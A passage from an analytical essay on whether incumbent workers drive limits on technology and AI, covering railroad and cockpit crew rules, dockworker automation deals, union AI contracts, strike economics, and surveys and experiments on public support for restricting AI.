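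The laws had little effect on whether Black children worked. Many of them worked on southern farms, and the minimum ages that states adopted in this period applied mainly to factories. So the laws gave the most protection where children competed with industrial workers, and the least to some of the poorest children. That pattern fits the workers' interests, but it also fits the reformers' focus on factories and the political power of southern landowners.

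Most of these limits still exist more than a century later, although employers keep challenging them. CSG Midwest's *Child Labor Laws Revisited* (2026) describes industry groups asking states to let teenagers do more kinds of work and stay later at night, partly because of labor shortages, while some legislators strengthen enforcement. The Economic Policy Institute, which favors stricter rules, warned in 2026 that the effort to strengthen them might be losing momentum even as violations rose. Few adults today worry about losing a job to a 13-year-old, so workers' self-interest can't be the main reason the rules survive.

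### The next substitute

Excluding cheaper workers helps existing workers only if employers hire them instead, and employers often had other options. After 1882 some western employers recruited Japanese and Mexican workers. In the eight states that Long and colleagues studied, the Japanese population rose from 158 in 1880 to 24,326 in 1900. White hostility rose with it, and an agreement with Japan in 1907 effectively stopped that migration too. Congress extended the restrictions to most of the rest of Asia in 1917, and in 1934 it limited Filipino immigration to fifty people a year. The western economy had still not made up for the loss of Chinese workers by 1940, so employers had not found enough substitutes.

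Queensland's white workers did better because the government paid growers to hire them. A limit on AI might need similar support. If a union won a ban on AI in customer service, some companies would rehire the staff, but others would move the work abroad or make customers use a website. A subsidy for human work would protect the jobs more reliably, but somebody would have to fund it every year.

### Who had a say

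The people these laws restricted had little influence over them. Chinese immigrants couldn't become citizens, children couldn't vote, and the braceros worked under an agreement between two governments. Other people decided what would be good for them, and were sometimes right, as the reformers probably were about children in factories.

The Pacific Islanders came closest to having a say in the debate. In 1902 about 3,000 of them petitioned King Edward VII, with help from missionaries. They pointed out that many of them now farmed, fished or kept shops, that their children went to state schools, and that some would be in danger if sent back to islands where others had taken their land. Deakin dismissed most of the signers as "ignorant savages" and claimed that they were acting for their employers. The Islanders kept lobbying, petitioning visiting governors and inviting members of parliament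 to see their homes. Islanders in the port of Mackay had founded an association in 1901, shortly before the Act passed, and in 1906 it hired a lawyer and sent two delegates to meet Deakin in Melbourne.

Their campaign, which Moore credits with real political skill, won exemptions for some Islanders, but Deakin refused to reconsider deportation itself. In October 1906, on the advice of a royal commission that had heard from the association, parliament exempted Islanders who had lived in Australia since 1886, owned land, had children at state schools or could show that returning would put their lives at risk. Officials allowed 1,654 people to stay. Almost 1,000 more avoided deportation anyway, several hundred of them by hiding in the bush with help from other Islanders and friendly white farmers.

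## Work rules and union contracts: limits on machines from railways to AI

Campaigners against convict, migrant and child labor mostly lobbied legislatures. Unions have also limited machines more directly, by bargaining with employers over how many people must run a train, fly an airliner or unload a ship. These disputes are unusually well documented, because a strike on the railroads or the docks alarms governments, which then appoint inquiries. The records often show what a union wanted, what reason it gave and what independent investigators thought of that reason. They probably exaggerate how often such limits collapse, though, because nobody investigates a work rule that employers accept.

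### Firemen on trains without a fire

The fireman on a steam locomotive tended the fire. Diesel locomotives have no fire, but American railroads kept firemen on them for decades because union agreements, and in some states "full-crew" laws, required it. The unions had good reason to worry about jobs, since railroad employment fell from 2 million in 1920 to 780,000 in 1960, according to Time's *Railroads*. In 1959 the companies began a publicity campaign against "featherbedding", or paying for workers they didn't need, which they said cost them $500 million a year. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still cites the fireman as a prominent example of unions resisting technology to keep up demand for their members' labor.

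In 1963 Congress imposed arbitration to prevent a national rail strike, which it had never done in peacetime. Time reported that the arbitrators ruled almost all of the 33,000 firemen on diesel freight and yard trains "not necessary". They eliminated 90% of the jobs over the objections of both union representatives on the panel, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Railroads* (1963). The union could choose which crews kept the other 10%, on grounds of safety or excessive workload.

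The arbitrators found that firemen did useful work and called it irresponsible to claim otherwise. But a brakeman usually rode in the cab of a freight train too, and the arbitrators thought his presence made the fireman unnecessary.

Their award could bind the two sides for only two years, and in November 1965 the union asked for many of the lost jobs back. Emergency Board No. 177 (1970), a presidential inquiry, heard the case five years later. The union presented charts linking rising accident rates to the loss of 18,000 firemen, and medical testimony about the stress on engineers who worked without a fireman. The railroads replied that the accident figures had little to do with firemen, and that restoring the jobs would raise the annual cost of firemen from $179 million to $412 million, about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income. The board found the union's safety evidence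 too weak, and noted that the neutral members of every earlier board had reached the same conclusion.

Those earlier findings had not settled the dispute, and the board thought only a voluntary agreement would. It recommended that the railroads hire no new firemen, keep the existing ones until they left, and create a job combining the duties of firemen and brakemen. The two sides had already accepted most of this in mediation. The board wrote that the combined job became feasible only after January 1969, when the firemen's union merged with three others, including one for brakemen. The merger also made the firemen a small minority, with about 20,000 jobs in a union of more than 262,000 members.

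In 1985 another presidential panel recommended phasing out the last 5,000 or so firemen's jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen's Jobs Are a Thing of the Past*. The railroads had finished replacing steam 26 years earlier, but the union still argued that firemen were needed in emergencies and that the job trained future engineers. This history fits the claim that a labor-driven limit lasts only as long as the workers behind it, since the rule's long final stage was mostly spent waiting for firemen to retire.

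Railroads cut brakemen next. Around 1990 the Santa Fe Railway won the right to run freight trains with as few as two people instead of four. Under the eastern region's deal, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Fe Gets OK to Reduce Train Crew Size*, workers who gave up their jobs within 90 days would receive $75,000 and everyone else $5,000. Those who stayed but lacked the seniority for regular work would draw 70% of their 1989 pay until the railroad recalled them or they left. The members approved the deal with 88% of the vote. If they had thought two-person crews were seriously dangerous, $5,000 would have been a strangely small sum to accept for them, although some may have expected to lose the jobs whatever they did.

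### The second person on the train

The average American train crew shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. Today the two are an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical problems. Unions have defended the conductor's job much more successfully than the jobs that were cut.

In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, proposed a two-person minimum for train crews in 2016. It dropped the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe, and it also tried to block state laws on crew size. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021. The FRA then adopted a two-person rule in April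 2024. Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, upheld the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* on 11 August 2026.

The rule allows one-person crews in several cases. A large railroad can run a train with one person if it submits a risk assessment and persuades the FRA that this would be at least as safe as using two. Smaller railroads usually need only notify the agency and adopt some safety measures, unless they want to start carrying hazardous materials with a one-person crew. Their existing one-person operations can continue, even with hazardous materials, if those operations began at least two years before the rule took effect.

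By Yandle's test, the FRA's rule looks partly labor-driven, because it requires a second person, and partly safety-driven, because it lets a railroad prove it can do without one. The rule is strictest for the largest railroads, all of which employ members of SMART-TD, the union that joined the case on the government's side. But these railroads also run the longest trains, some nearly three miles long, so either motive could explain why the rule is strictest for them.

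The agency still had no statistics showing that one-person crews crash more. It relied on research into the mental demands of the work, recent failures of an automatic braking system, and a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. It also cited public comments, including a former engineer's account of a conductor who ran out onto the front of a locomotive to warn a child on the track. The dissenting judge objected that the agency had not connected the rise in accidents to crew size. The majority answered that major rail accidents are rare and catastrophic, so a regulator need not wait until enough have happened to provide statistical certainty.

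That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is weak evidence that the second person prevents many deaths. More than 98.5% of the roughly 13,500 public comments supported the rule, but that adds little because unions are good at getting their members to write. The better evidence is that when the train is stopped, the conductor does things that neither the engineer nor the software can do, such as setting hand brakes on the cars or helping to clear a blocked crossing for an ambulance. The union's case for firemen was weaker because a brakeman already sat in the same cab.

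The railroads complained in court that the two-person crew rule was "locking the American rail industry into the past", according to Railway Age's *USDOT Calls on Appeals Court to Reject Petitions*. They also said the FRA had ignored the rule's labor cost. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court discounted this cost partly because the agency might approve some one-person crews. National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1* argues that the Biden administration used safety as a pretext for a requirement Congress had refused to pass. But the Trump administration defended the rule, so it has survived one change of party in the White House.

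A later administration could still repeal it, so BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, wants Congress to put it into law. The union also wants the law to require a certified engineer and a certified conductor, so that it protects "the qualified professionals who perform the work" as well as crew size. This would protect two particular occupations, although a trained conductor is presumably also more useful in an emergency than an untrained one.

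### The third and second seats in the cockpit

Airline pilots had a similar argument over a third person in the cockpit, usually a flight engineer who monitored the engines and other systems. Komons (1987) dates the controversy from 1947 to 1981 in *The third man*, a history published by the Federal Aviation Administration. The dispute reached a crisis in August 1980, when the agency approved a new airliner, the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, for a crew of two. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) said the jets then in production needed three.

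The pilots planned a walkout for 2 March 1981 but called it off in a deal that led to an inquiry. On 5 March, President Reagan appointed the three members of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) and asked them to consider the planned Boeing 757 and 767 as well as the DC-9-80. They reported on 2 July. They found that two people could fly the DC-9-80 safely without a third, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)*.

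This inquiry did in four months what several boards had failed to do for the railroads in more than twenty years. One likely reason is that the pilots had given up their walkout in exchange for the inquiry, which made the result hard to reject. The question also concerned new models of aircraft, so airlines could introduce two-person crews as they replaced their fleets, without having to remove anyone from the cockpits of older planes.

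The pilots' union ALPA now campaigns to keep two pilots on the flight deck. Manufacturers and airlines have pressed European regulators to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests, and eventually to allow flights with only one pilot. According to ALPA's *RCO Update the Fight to Keep Two Pilots on the Flight Deck* (2025), the leaders of the European Union's aviation safety agency have publicly acknowledged that nobody has shown that leaving one pilot alone during the cruise is as safe as today's two-pilot flights. The agency has shifted part of its work to "smart cockpits" instead, but the union expects the pressure to continue.

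The pilots' union had an interest in jobs in both disputes, so that interest can't explain why it lost the third cockpit seat but has so far kept the second. The safety evidence explains the difference better. A regulator had already approved the two-person DC-9-80 when the union objected to it, whereas regulators today share the union's doubts about flying with one pilot. Pilots also have a selfish reason to care about safety, apart from pay, because they are on the plane.

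### The dockers who sold their work rules

Longshoremen on the Pacific coast had rules that set the size of work gangs, limited how much cargo a sling could carry and required them to handle some goods more than once. On 18 October 1960 their union, the ILWU, agreed to give up these rules. The agreement, reproduced in ILWU Local 19's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement (M&M)* (1960), let employers change their methods and use labor-saving devices as long as they followed the contract's safety provisions. In return, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, the workers received benefits to protect them against the effect of machines on their daily work and job security.

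FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* explains that the union's leaders had decided they could not fight new technology forever, and that they were isolated from the rest of the labor movement. The agreement saved the industry about $200 million between 1960 and 1966. Employers paid roughly $29 million into a fund for the workers over that period, so they kept most of the gain even after some wage increases. The agreement guaranteed income, job security and pensions to the longshoremen of the time, but gave nothing to people who might have become longshoremen later, who had no vote on it.

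By 1963 the ILWU was complaining that employers were raising productivity by making people work harder instead of buying machines. Air Freight News describes the union demanding forklifts and faster mechanization while the employers resisted. Once the members' incomes were secure, they wanted the machines that the old rules had kept out. This is good evidence that they had objected to losing work and pay. They had kept the rules on safety separately.

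The peace lasted about a decade. In 1971 and 1972 some 15,000 longshoremen closed the Pacific ports for a total of 134 days in another dispute over mechanized freight. Employers kept buying concessions. A 2002 contract, which the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck* compares to the 1960 agreement, let them use computerized tracking, optical scanners and remote cameras. In exchange, the maximum yearly pension for a worker with at least 35 years' service would rise from $39,900 to $63,000, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. By then the union had 10,500 members at the ports. In 2008 the employers won an explicit right to automate, which led to two automated terminals in Southern California, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Summary Letter to Los Angeles Board of Harbor Commissioners*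 (2019).

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association, which has held out for a ban. After a three-day strike in October 2024, it won a six-year contract that prohibits fully automated terminals and equipment. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing. The union also won a raise of about 62% over the contract's term without giving up the ban. The contract expires in September 2030, when employers can offer money to end the ban or try to outlast a strike.

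### What ends a limit, and what keeps it

In these cases, an inquiry that rejected the safety claim rarely ended a limit by itself. The firemen's union lost the argument several times but kept some of the jobs, because railroads still had to reach a settlement with people who could stop the trains. The usual settlement was a buyout, either in cash, as at Santa Fe, or through a promise that nobody would lose a job they already had. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, workers have reason to distrust such deals because the machines may destroy the power they would need to enforce them. The longshoremen and the Santa Fe crews accepted them anyway. The Teamsters may be open to a similar deal on self-driving vehicles. In *How Major Labor Unions are Positioning on AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2025), one of their leaders said the union would fight automation intended simply to eliminate labor costs without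 sharing the gains with workers.

Customers can also avoid a limit by switching to a competitor it doesn't cover. Railroad unions could control every train in the country and still lose freight to trucks. When Burlington Northern reached a smaller-crew agreement covering 5,100 union members, it said the deal would help it compete with trucking, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Railroad Union Agrees to Smaller Crews* (1991). Employers can avoid a limit too, by using machines where it doesn't apply. In January 2026, the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea declared that no humanoid robot could enter the company's plants without a labor-management agreement. Hyundai planned to use the robots first at its non-union factory in the US state of Georgia.

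A shrinking union loses political power, and if it merges with others, its remaining members have less influence in the merged organization, as happened to the firemen. But employers can afford to pay a small group well. The West Coast longshoremen grew richer as their numbers fell, because ships still could not be loaded or unloaded without them.

This kind of choke point seems to affect the price of ending a limit more than whether it ends. Laws do more to preserve limits, because they also cover non-union employers and don't expire with a contract. When the 1970 board planned the phase-out of firemen, it had to keep the jobs that state full-crew laws required, and it asked the union to stop opposing repeal of those laws. Because politicians can repeal laws, the limits most likely to last are those with a safety reason that holds up under scrutiny. Two-pilot cockpits have all of these advantages.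 A ban on AI in a law firm or design studio would be much harder to keep, because the work can quickly move to another firm and few people would think using AI there was dangerous.

### What AI contracts require

The best-known union limits on AI came from the Hollywood strikes of 2023. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) summarizes what each union won.

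Under the Writers Guild of America (WGA) agreement, AI-generated text did not count as literary or source material, so a studio could not use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay. A writer could use AI if the studio consented, but the studio could not require it. The studio also had to tell writers when material it gave them was AI-generated. The agreement did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' work.

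SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, won a rule that producers must get a performer's informed consent before creating or using a digital replica of them. Producers generally owed the performer payment and residuals, the fees for later showings. They had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain before using a wholly synthetic performer. They could not use replicas simply to avoid hiring background actors.

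Most of these terms are closer to equalization than to exclusion. A machine-made draft saves a studio much less money if the studio must still pay the writer who works from it as the author. An actor's replica also saves less when the actor must agree to it and be paid. The terms let writers use AI themselves, as we would expect from workers who hope to profit from it as an assistant. They do less for people whom a studio never hires. A producer who replaces an entire production with generated video has no writer to pay and no actor to copy, and the right to bargain over synthetic performers does not let the union refuse them.

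Vague wording is another risk. During SAG-AFTRA's ratification vote, one critic warned that producers might replace an actor with a replica if they kept a scene "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded", according to New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* (2024). Disputes over wording usually go to arbitration, where a neutral professional interprets the contract.

Newsrooms are an early example of how that works. By May 2025, more than three dozen journalists' union contracts included language on AI, Marciniak reports. The stronger clauses protected union members' work, required journalists to oversee what AI produced and set enforceable limits on how employers could use it. Late that year, an arbitrator ruled that the news company Politico had broken its contract by introducing AI tools without proper notice or human oversight. This suggests that a contract rule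 requiring human decisions can be enforced, provided the union can see what the employer is doing. Politico's journalists could easily see AI summaries on their own website, but a writer may never find out that a studio executive's notes came from a chatbot.

Some unions have settled for compensation. In 2023, the hotel workers' union in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for members who lose their jobs to technology. A room cleaner with ten years' service would get $20,000, which is unlikely to stop a hotel from buying a machine that saves her wages every year. The deal resembles the Santa Fe buyout, except that the union agreed to the price before the machine arrived.

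In Denmark, the cleaning platform Hilfr agreed with the union 3F in 2024 to treat its cleaners as employees and to take responsibility for decisions made by its software. Cleaners can challenge those decisions through the ordinary system for labor disputes. The platform also links to a union-run online "clubhouse", where cleaners who may never meet at work can talk without the company watching. The agreement restricts how software manages cleaners but barely addresses whether the company may replace them with robots.

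### How many workers these limits cover

These contracts cover few of the people whose work AI could do. Marciniak cites a study by Eurofound, an EU research agency, in which 20% of services-sector unions reported a company or sector agreement that addressed AI, and 42% were in talks or negotiations on the subject. Both figures are shares of unions, not workers, so they may mislead if the unions with agreements are unusually large or small. In both, a clause about training also counts the same as one that protects jobs. Several of the European agreements Marciniak describes concern information, consultation and retraining, and would not stop an employer from replacing anyone.

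Coverage is probably much lower in the United States, where only about 10% of employees, and about 6% of those in the private sector, belonged to a union in 2024. Some of the largest unions have also done little about AI in their contracts. Mills Rodrigo found that the United Auto Workers had said little publicly about AI and that the union's contracts mentioned it only briefly, if at all.

Contracts leave the largest gaps in protection for the workers under the most immediate threat. A newspaper's contract protects its staff but may leave out its freelancers and subcontractors. Their work is easier to replace because an editor can stop commissioning a freelancer without dismissing anyone. A strong contract could make this worse, because if staff are harder to replace, freelancers become the obvious place to save money. Similarly, when male unions kept prison labor out of their trades, it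 moved into women's work.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes to close the gap by making it easier to form unions and bargain. It notes that unions have already won protections against surveillance and job loss. But those protections were won by workers who had managed to organize, often in industries with strong unions, so they are weak evidence of what a new union of customer-service agents could win while its employer was already replacing them.

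### Can people strike against a machine that does their job?

All of these contracts depend on the threat of a strike, and a strike works by costing the employer money. AI weakens the threat if it can do the strikers' work.

Suppose a company sells $1 million worth of services a week and pays its workers $600,000, with no other costs. It normally makes $400,000, and during a complete shutdown it makes nothing. If an AI system that costs almost nothing to run could keep half of the sales going during a strike, the company would pay no wages and make $500,000 a week, more than usual. A strike to keep that system out would then give the company a profitable opportunity to test it. The strike would stop reducing the company's profit once AI could maintain 40% of sales, long before it could do the whole job.

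About 675,000 American telephone workers went on strike for three weeks in August 1983. Automatic switches connected most calls as usual, and managers filled in for the operators. Repairs and installations still piled up, and the strikers won a raise.

Those unfinished repairs suggest a reply to the argument. The example assumes that a company can sell half of its services when AI does half of the work, but many services are worthless until someone finishes the last step. A ship can't leave until someone secures its containers, even if software has planned the loading perfectly. The few people who do the remaining work may then have more power than before, as the West Coast longshoremen did. This does little for the workers whose steps the machine has taken over unless the remaining workers are willing to strike on their behalf, and American law forbids most strikes in support of another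 company's workers.

Laws can also keep a strike effective. As long as a railroad needs the FRA's permission to run a train with fewer than two people, it can't respond to a walkout by letting software drive. A legal requirement for a human decision would protect strikes by doctors or loan officers in the same way. Unions may therefore gain more from winning such laws while their strikes are still effective than from winning another contract, which they will have to renegotiate in a few years with less power. To get those laws, they need the support of voters outside their occupations.

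## Surveys and experiments: why people want AI limited

Most Americans want AI restricted in some way, so unions have many potential allies outside their own occupations. Which limits these potential allies would support depends on why they want AI restricted. Polls measure what people say they worry about much better than they predict what people will vote, strike or pay for, because telling a pollster that you are concerned requires no sacrifice.

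Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured the gap between intention and action in a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one of three petitions about automation and AI, and about 3% of the sample signed when given a link at the end of the survey. Having to open another website probably discouraged some people, but going on strike is much harder than that.

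### What people worry about

In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 American adults what impact AI would have on six areas over the next ten years (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The share expecting a negative impact was 69% for personal privacy, 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs, 51% for the accuracy of news and information, 48% for the environment and 40% for education. The margin of error was about 3.5 points, so children's safety and jobs were nearly tied. Privacy also ranked ahead of jobs in an April Fox News poll, in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation in the United States (Balara, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 2026).

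The Annenberg survey had no question about losing control of AI, but polls that cover it also find widespread concern. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming it.

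These polls don't show that Americans fear extinction more than loss of privacy, because Annenberg asked what people expected, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. The figure for jobs also depends on the question. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, published in March as *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% thought AI was likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, which would put jobs level with privacy. The polls don't yield a single ranking of fears, but they show that job loss is one of several widespread worries, and that it came first in neither poll that asked about both jobs and privacy.

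Many of the limits people say they want would suit both a union and a safety campaigner. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten want it kept under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That question at least mentioned a downside, though not one that most respondents would expect to affect them personally.

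One question in the March poll comes close to testing whether people still want a limit when the safety reason for it is removed. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine proof that an AI tool reads medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Few respondents can have been radiologists, so most weren't protecting their own jobs. But the question didn't remove the safety reason completely, since a human and an AI together might catch mistakes that either would miss alone.

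People can also have a material interest in limiting AI that is unrelated to work. In the same poll, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community. Quinnipiac gave these opponents three reasons to choose from, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Among supporters of a local data center, 77% cited job creation. So when unions campaign for a pause on data centers, some of their allies will be worried about electricity bills, and some workers will oppose the pause.

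### Their own jobs or other people's

The theory that incumbent workers drive limits on AI is mainly about workers' fear for their own jobs, but fear for other people's jobs seems to be much more common. In the March Quinnipiac poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, less than half the share of adults who expected fewer jobs overall. Among white-collar workers, 71% expected fewer jobs, as did 73% of blue-collar workers.

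However, concern about one's own job is growing; it was 21% in April 2025. It also looks more common when the question includes smaller losses. In an Annenberg center survey in February and March 2026, 29% of all adults worried about losing their job *or having their hours cut* because of AI. Since 30% of the sample wasn't working, that comes to about 41% of those who were.

If personal risk drove the demand for limits, the age groups most worried about their own work should be the keenest on regulation. The same Annenberg survey shows roughly the opposite:

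| Age | Worried about own job or hours | Government has done too little to regulate AI |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 70% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 57% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 65% |
| 65 and over | 8% | 73% |

Most of the oldest group had no job to lose. The differences were smaller in the summer survey, but people aged 30 to 49 were still the least likely to say the government had done too little. This evidence is only suggestive, because age groups differ in many ways and "regulate AI" can mean anything from privacy rules to a ban. Comparing parties suggests the opposite, since Democrats were more worried than Republicans about their own work (35% to 21%) and more likely to want regulation (77% to 53%), although Democrats tend to favor regulation in general.

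Battiston and colleagues provide better evidence because they randomly assigned respondents to read either a fictional politician's statement about automation and AI or no statement. One version warned of lost jobs and worse working conditions and promised to protect workers. Another promised higher productivity and new jobs, and a third combined the two. Of those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The first version raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer.

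It didn't make people think they were more likely to lose their *own* jobs. Battiston and colleagues conclude that respondents were mostly concerned about workers in general, which political scientists call a sociotropic concern. That seems right for this experiment, though a speech about the whole economy is poorly suited to making people fear for their own jobs.

The pessimistic statement made no significant difference to whether people were willing to sign a petition, and the other two reduced willingness by about 3 points. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer had any detectable effect on the respondents' policy preferences.

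Some voters want to limit AI to protect other people's jobs, such as those of truck drivers. Their motive is mostly neither self-interest nor concern for safety. They are more like the British petitioners who opposed slavery even though they didn't compete with slaves for work. A union could win these voters' support by talking openly about jobs, without having to frame its case around safety.

### Do threatened workers want more limits?

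Political scientists used to assume that people threatened by technology would mainly want compensation, such as unemployment benefits. More recent research finds that people also have views about how fast technology should spread. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) cite several such studies, including one by Kuo and colleagues on who wants to accelerate digitalization.

The evidence that exposed workers want more limits is mixed. *Technological risk and policy preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), a survey in Spain, found that most workers thought new technology had a positive effect on their workplace, while a minority were concerned. According to a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, workers' objective risk of losing their jobs to machines did not predict their support for slowing or stopping technological change, so risk alone doesn't seem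 to be enough to make workers want limits.

*Unpacking Technological Risks* (Bicchi, Kuo and Gallego, 2025) also used survey data from Spain and distinguished between kinds of worry. People who feared that a machine would replace them were modestly more likely to support some forms of redistribution. Those who felt "technostress", or had a general unease about technology at work, were more likely to support limits on the technology but not redistribution. These are correlations, but they fit poorly with the simplest version of the self-interest theory, in which fear of replacement should lead to a demand for limits. Technostress is still a personal concern, though, because a worker who wants to stop software from making her job miserable would benefit from limits even if she expects to keep the job.

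Experiments that tell people their own work is under threat have had different results. Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, gave people news about how technology would affect either routine or white-collar jobs. They expected the news to increase support for regulation, especially among people with the type of job it described. People's average response to the news was modest, but those who knew more about technology responded strongly in the expected way.

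Two other experiments, summarized by Battiston and colleagues and by Haslberger and colleagues, suggest that how the threat is presented could matter. In a 2025 study, Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for an automation tax and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. In a 2022 study, Zhang gave people information about the risks of automation, either in general or for their own jobs. The information changed their beliefs about the risks but not their policy preferences. One plausible explanation is that self-interest begins to matter once workers can see, or already understand, how AI would do their work.

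Using AI can instead reduce support for limiting it. For *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. In July 2023 they encouraged 504 of them to use it for three tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing texts and answering questions about a difficult one. The others did the same tasks without it. The ChatGPT users were no more afraid of losing their own jobs. They were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it, but more supportive of government training programs.

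Haslberger and colleagues interpret this as concern for other workers outweighing self-interest. The support for training fits that interpretation, but the lower support for limits also fits self-interest, because the same people became more likely to think AI would benefit people like them. Annenberg's summer survey shows a similar combination. Heavy AI users were less likely than people who hadn't used AI in the past month to expect a negative impact on the country (29% compared with 54%), but almost equally likely to expect a negative impact on jobs (57% compared with 58%).

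The British results may already be out of date. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* points out that the study took place before AI was well established in workplaces, and that people may fear more for their own jobs as companies use it more. An analysis of an OECD survey, summarized in IFOW's *AI, the Future of Work, and the Politics of the Welfare State*, found anxiety about AI at every level of education, not just among the less educated workers who suffered much of the harm from earlier automation. It linked this anxiety to growing support for a robot tax or a basic income.

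On balance, the surveys suggest that people want limits more often out of concern for workers in general than out of self-interest. The experiments don't rule out self-interest among people who recognize a threat to their own work. Together, these findings would be compatible with Olson's theory, since a union whose members fear for their jobs can supply most of the effort behind a limit even if most of the limit's supporters have other reasons.

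### Job loss or catastrophe?

A campaign to limit AI has to decide whether to warn people about unemployment or about disaster, but none of these experiments directly compares the two warnings. The polls can't be used to compare them either, because the 86% who supported safety standards and the 64% who wanted politicians to intervene were answering different questions in different years.

The closest evidence comes from three experiments by political scientists at the University of Zurich, with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. People were more concerned about the present harms than about catastrophe, according to AlphaGalileo's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.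 Job loss might count as a present harm where layoffs have begun, but for most people it is still a prediction. People can also worry more about one problem but be more willing to accept strict rules to prevent another.

Other experiments give campaigners some reason to doubt that job loss is a winning argument. Borwein and colleagues found in 2024 that automation and AI did less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promised to protect workers. Voters may find it easier to blame a foreign rival than a machine. If Bicchi and colleagues' findings apply elsewhere, people who fear being replaced may respond to a warning about jobs by asking for money instead of a limit on AI.

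Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found strong support for regulating AI in seven countries. Their experiment concerns choices such as innovation versus safety and national versus international rules, so it doesn't show which reason for a limit is more persuasive. A direct test would propose the same limit to everyone, such as a human operator in every heavy truck, and randomly vary whether the argument for it concerned jobs, crashes or loss of control. If each argument persuaded about half of its audience, researchers would need roughly 4,400 people per argument to detect a three-percentage-point difference reliably. They would also need to measure actions, such as donating or writing to a legislator, rather than just opinions.

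## Laws, regulators and companies: where current limits on AI came from

Worry about AI restricts its use only when legislatures, regulators or companies act on it. What these institutions have done so far is therefore better evidence than a poll for judging whether limits on AI come mainly from incumbent workers.

### What members of parliament propose

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments from January 2023 to April 2026. A search for AI and automation terms in many languages found 19,411 possibly relevant speeches. A language model then picked out the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. It labeled each by its view of AI (a threat, an opportunity or both) and by the responses the speaker proposed. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party. As a check, a person coded 538 speeches by hand. The model matched this coder 97.8%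 of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work, and was somewhat less accurate on the proposed responses.

Speakers proposed supporting AI about two and a half times as often as restricting it. Enablement and investment, such as public money for AI infrastructure or support for firms that adopt AI, made up 55.2% of all the responses they proposed. Regulation and restriction made up 21.8%, training 20.6%, and compensation, such as unemployment benefits, 2.3%.

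Radical-left parties are the only ones that mainly want restriction. In roughly nine in ten of their speeches with a clear view of AI, they present it as a threat to work. Green parties propose regulating AI and enabling it about equally often. Social democrats, the traditional allies of organized labor, lean toward enabling it. The radical right resembles the mainstream right, which presents AI as an opportunity in more than 80% of its speeches, even though several studies have linked workers' exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that the radical right is more comfortable talking about national competition than about workplace regulation.

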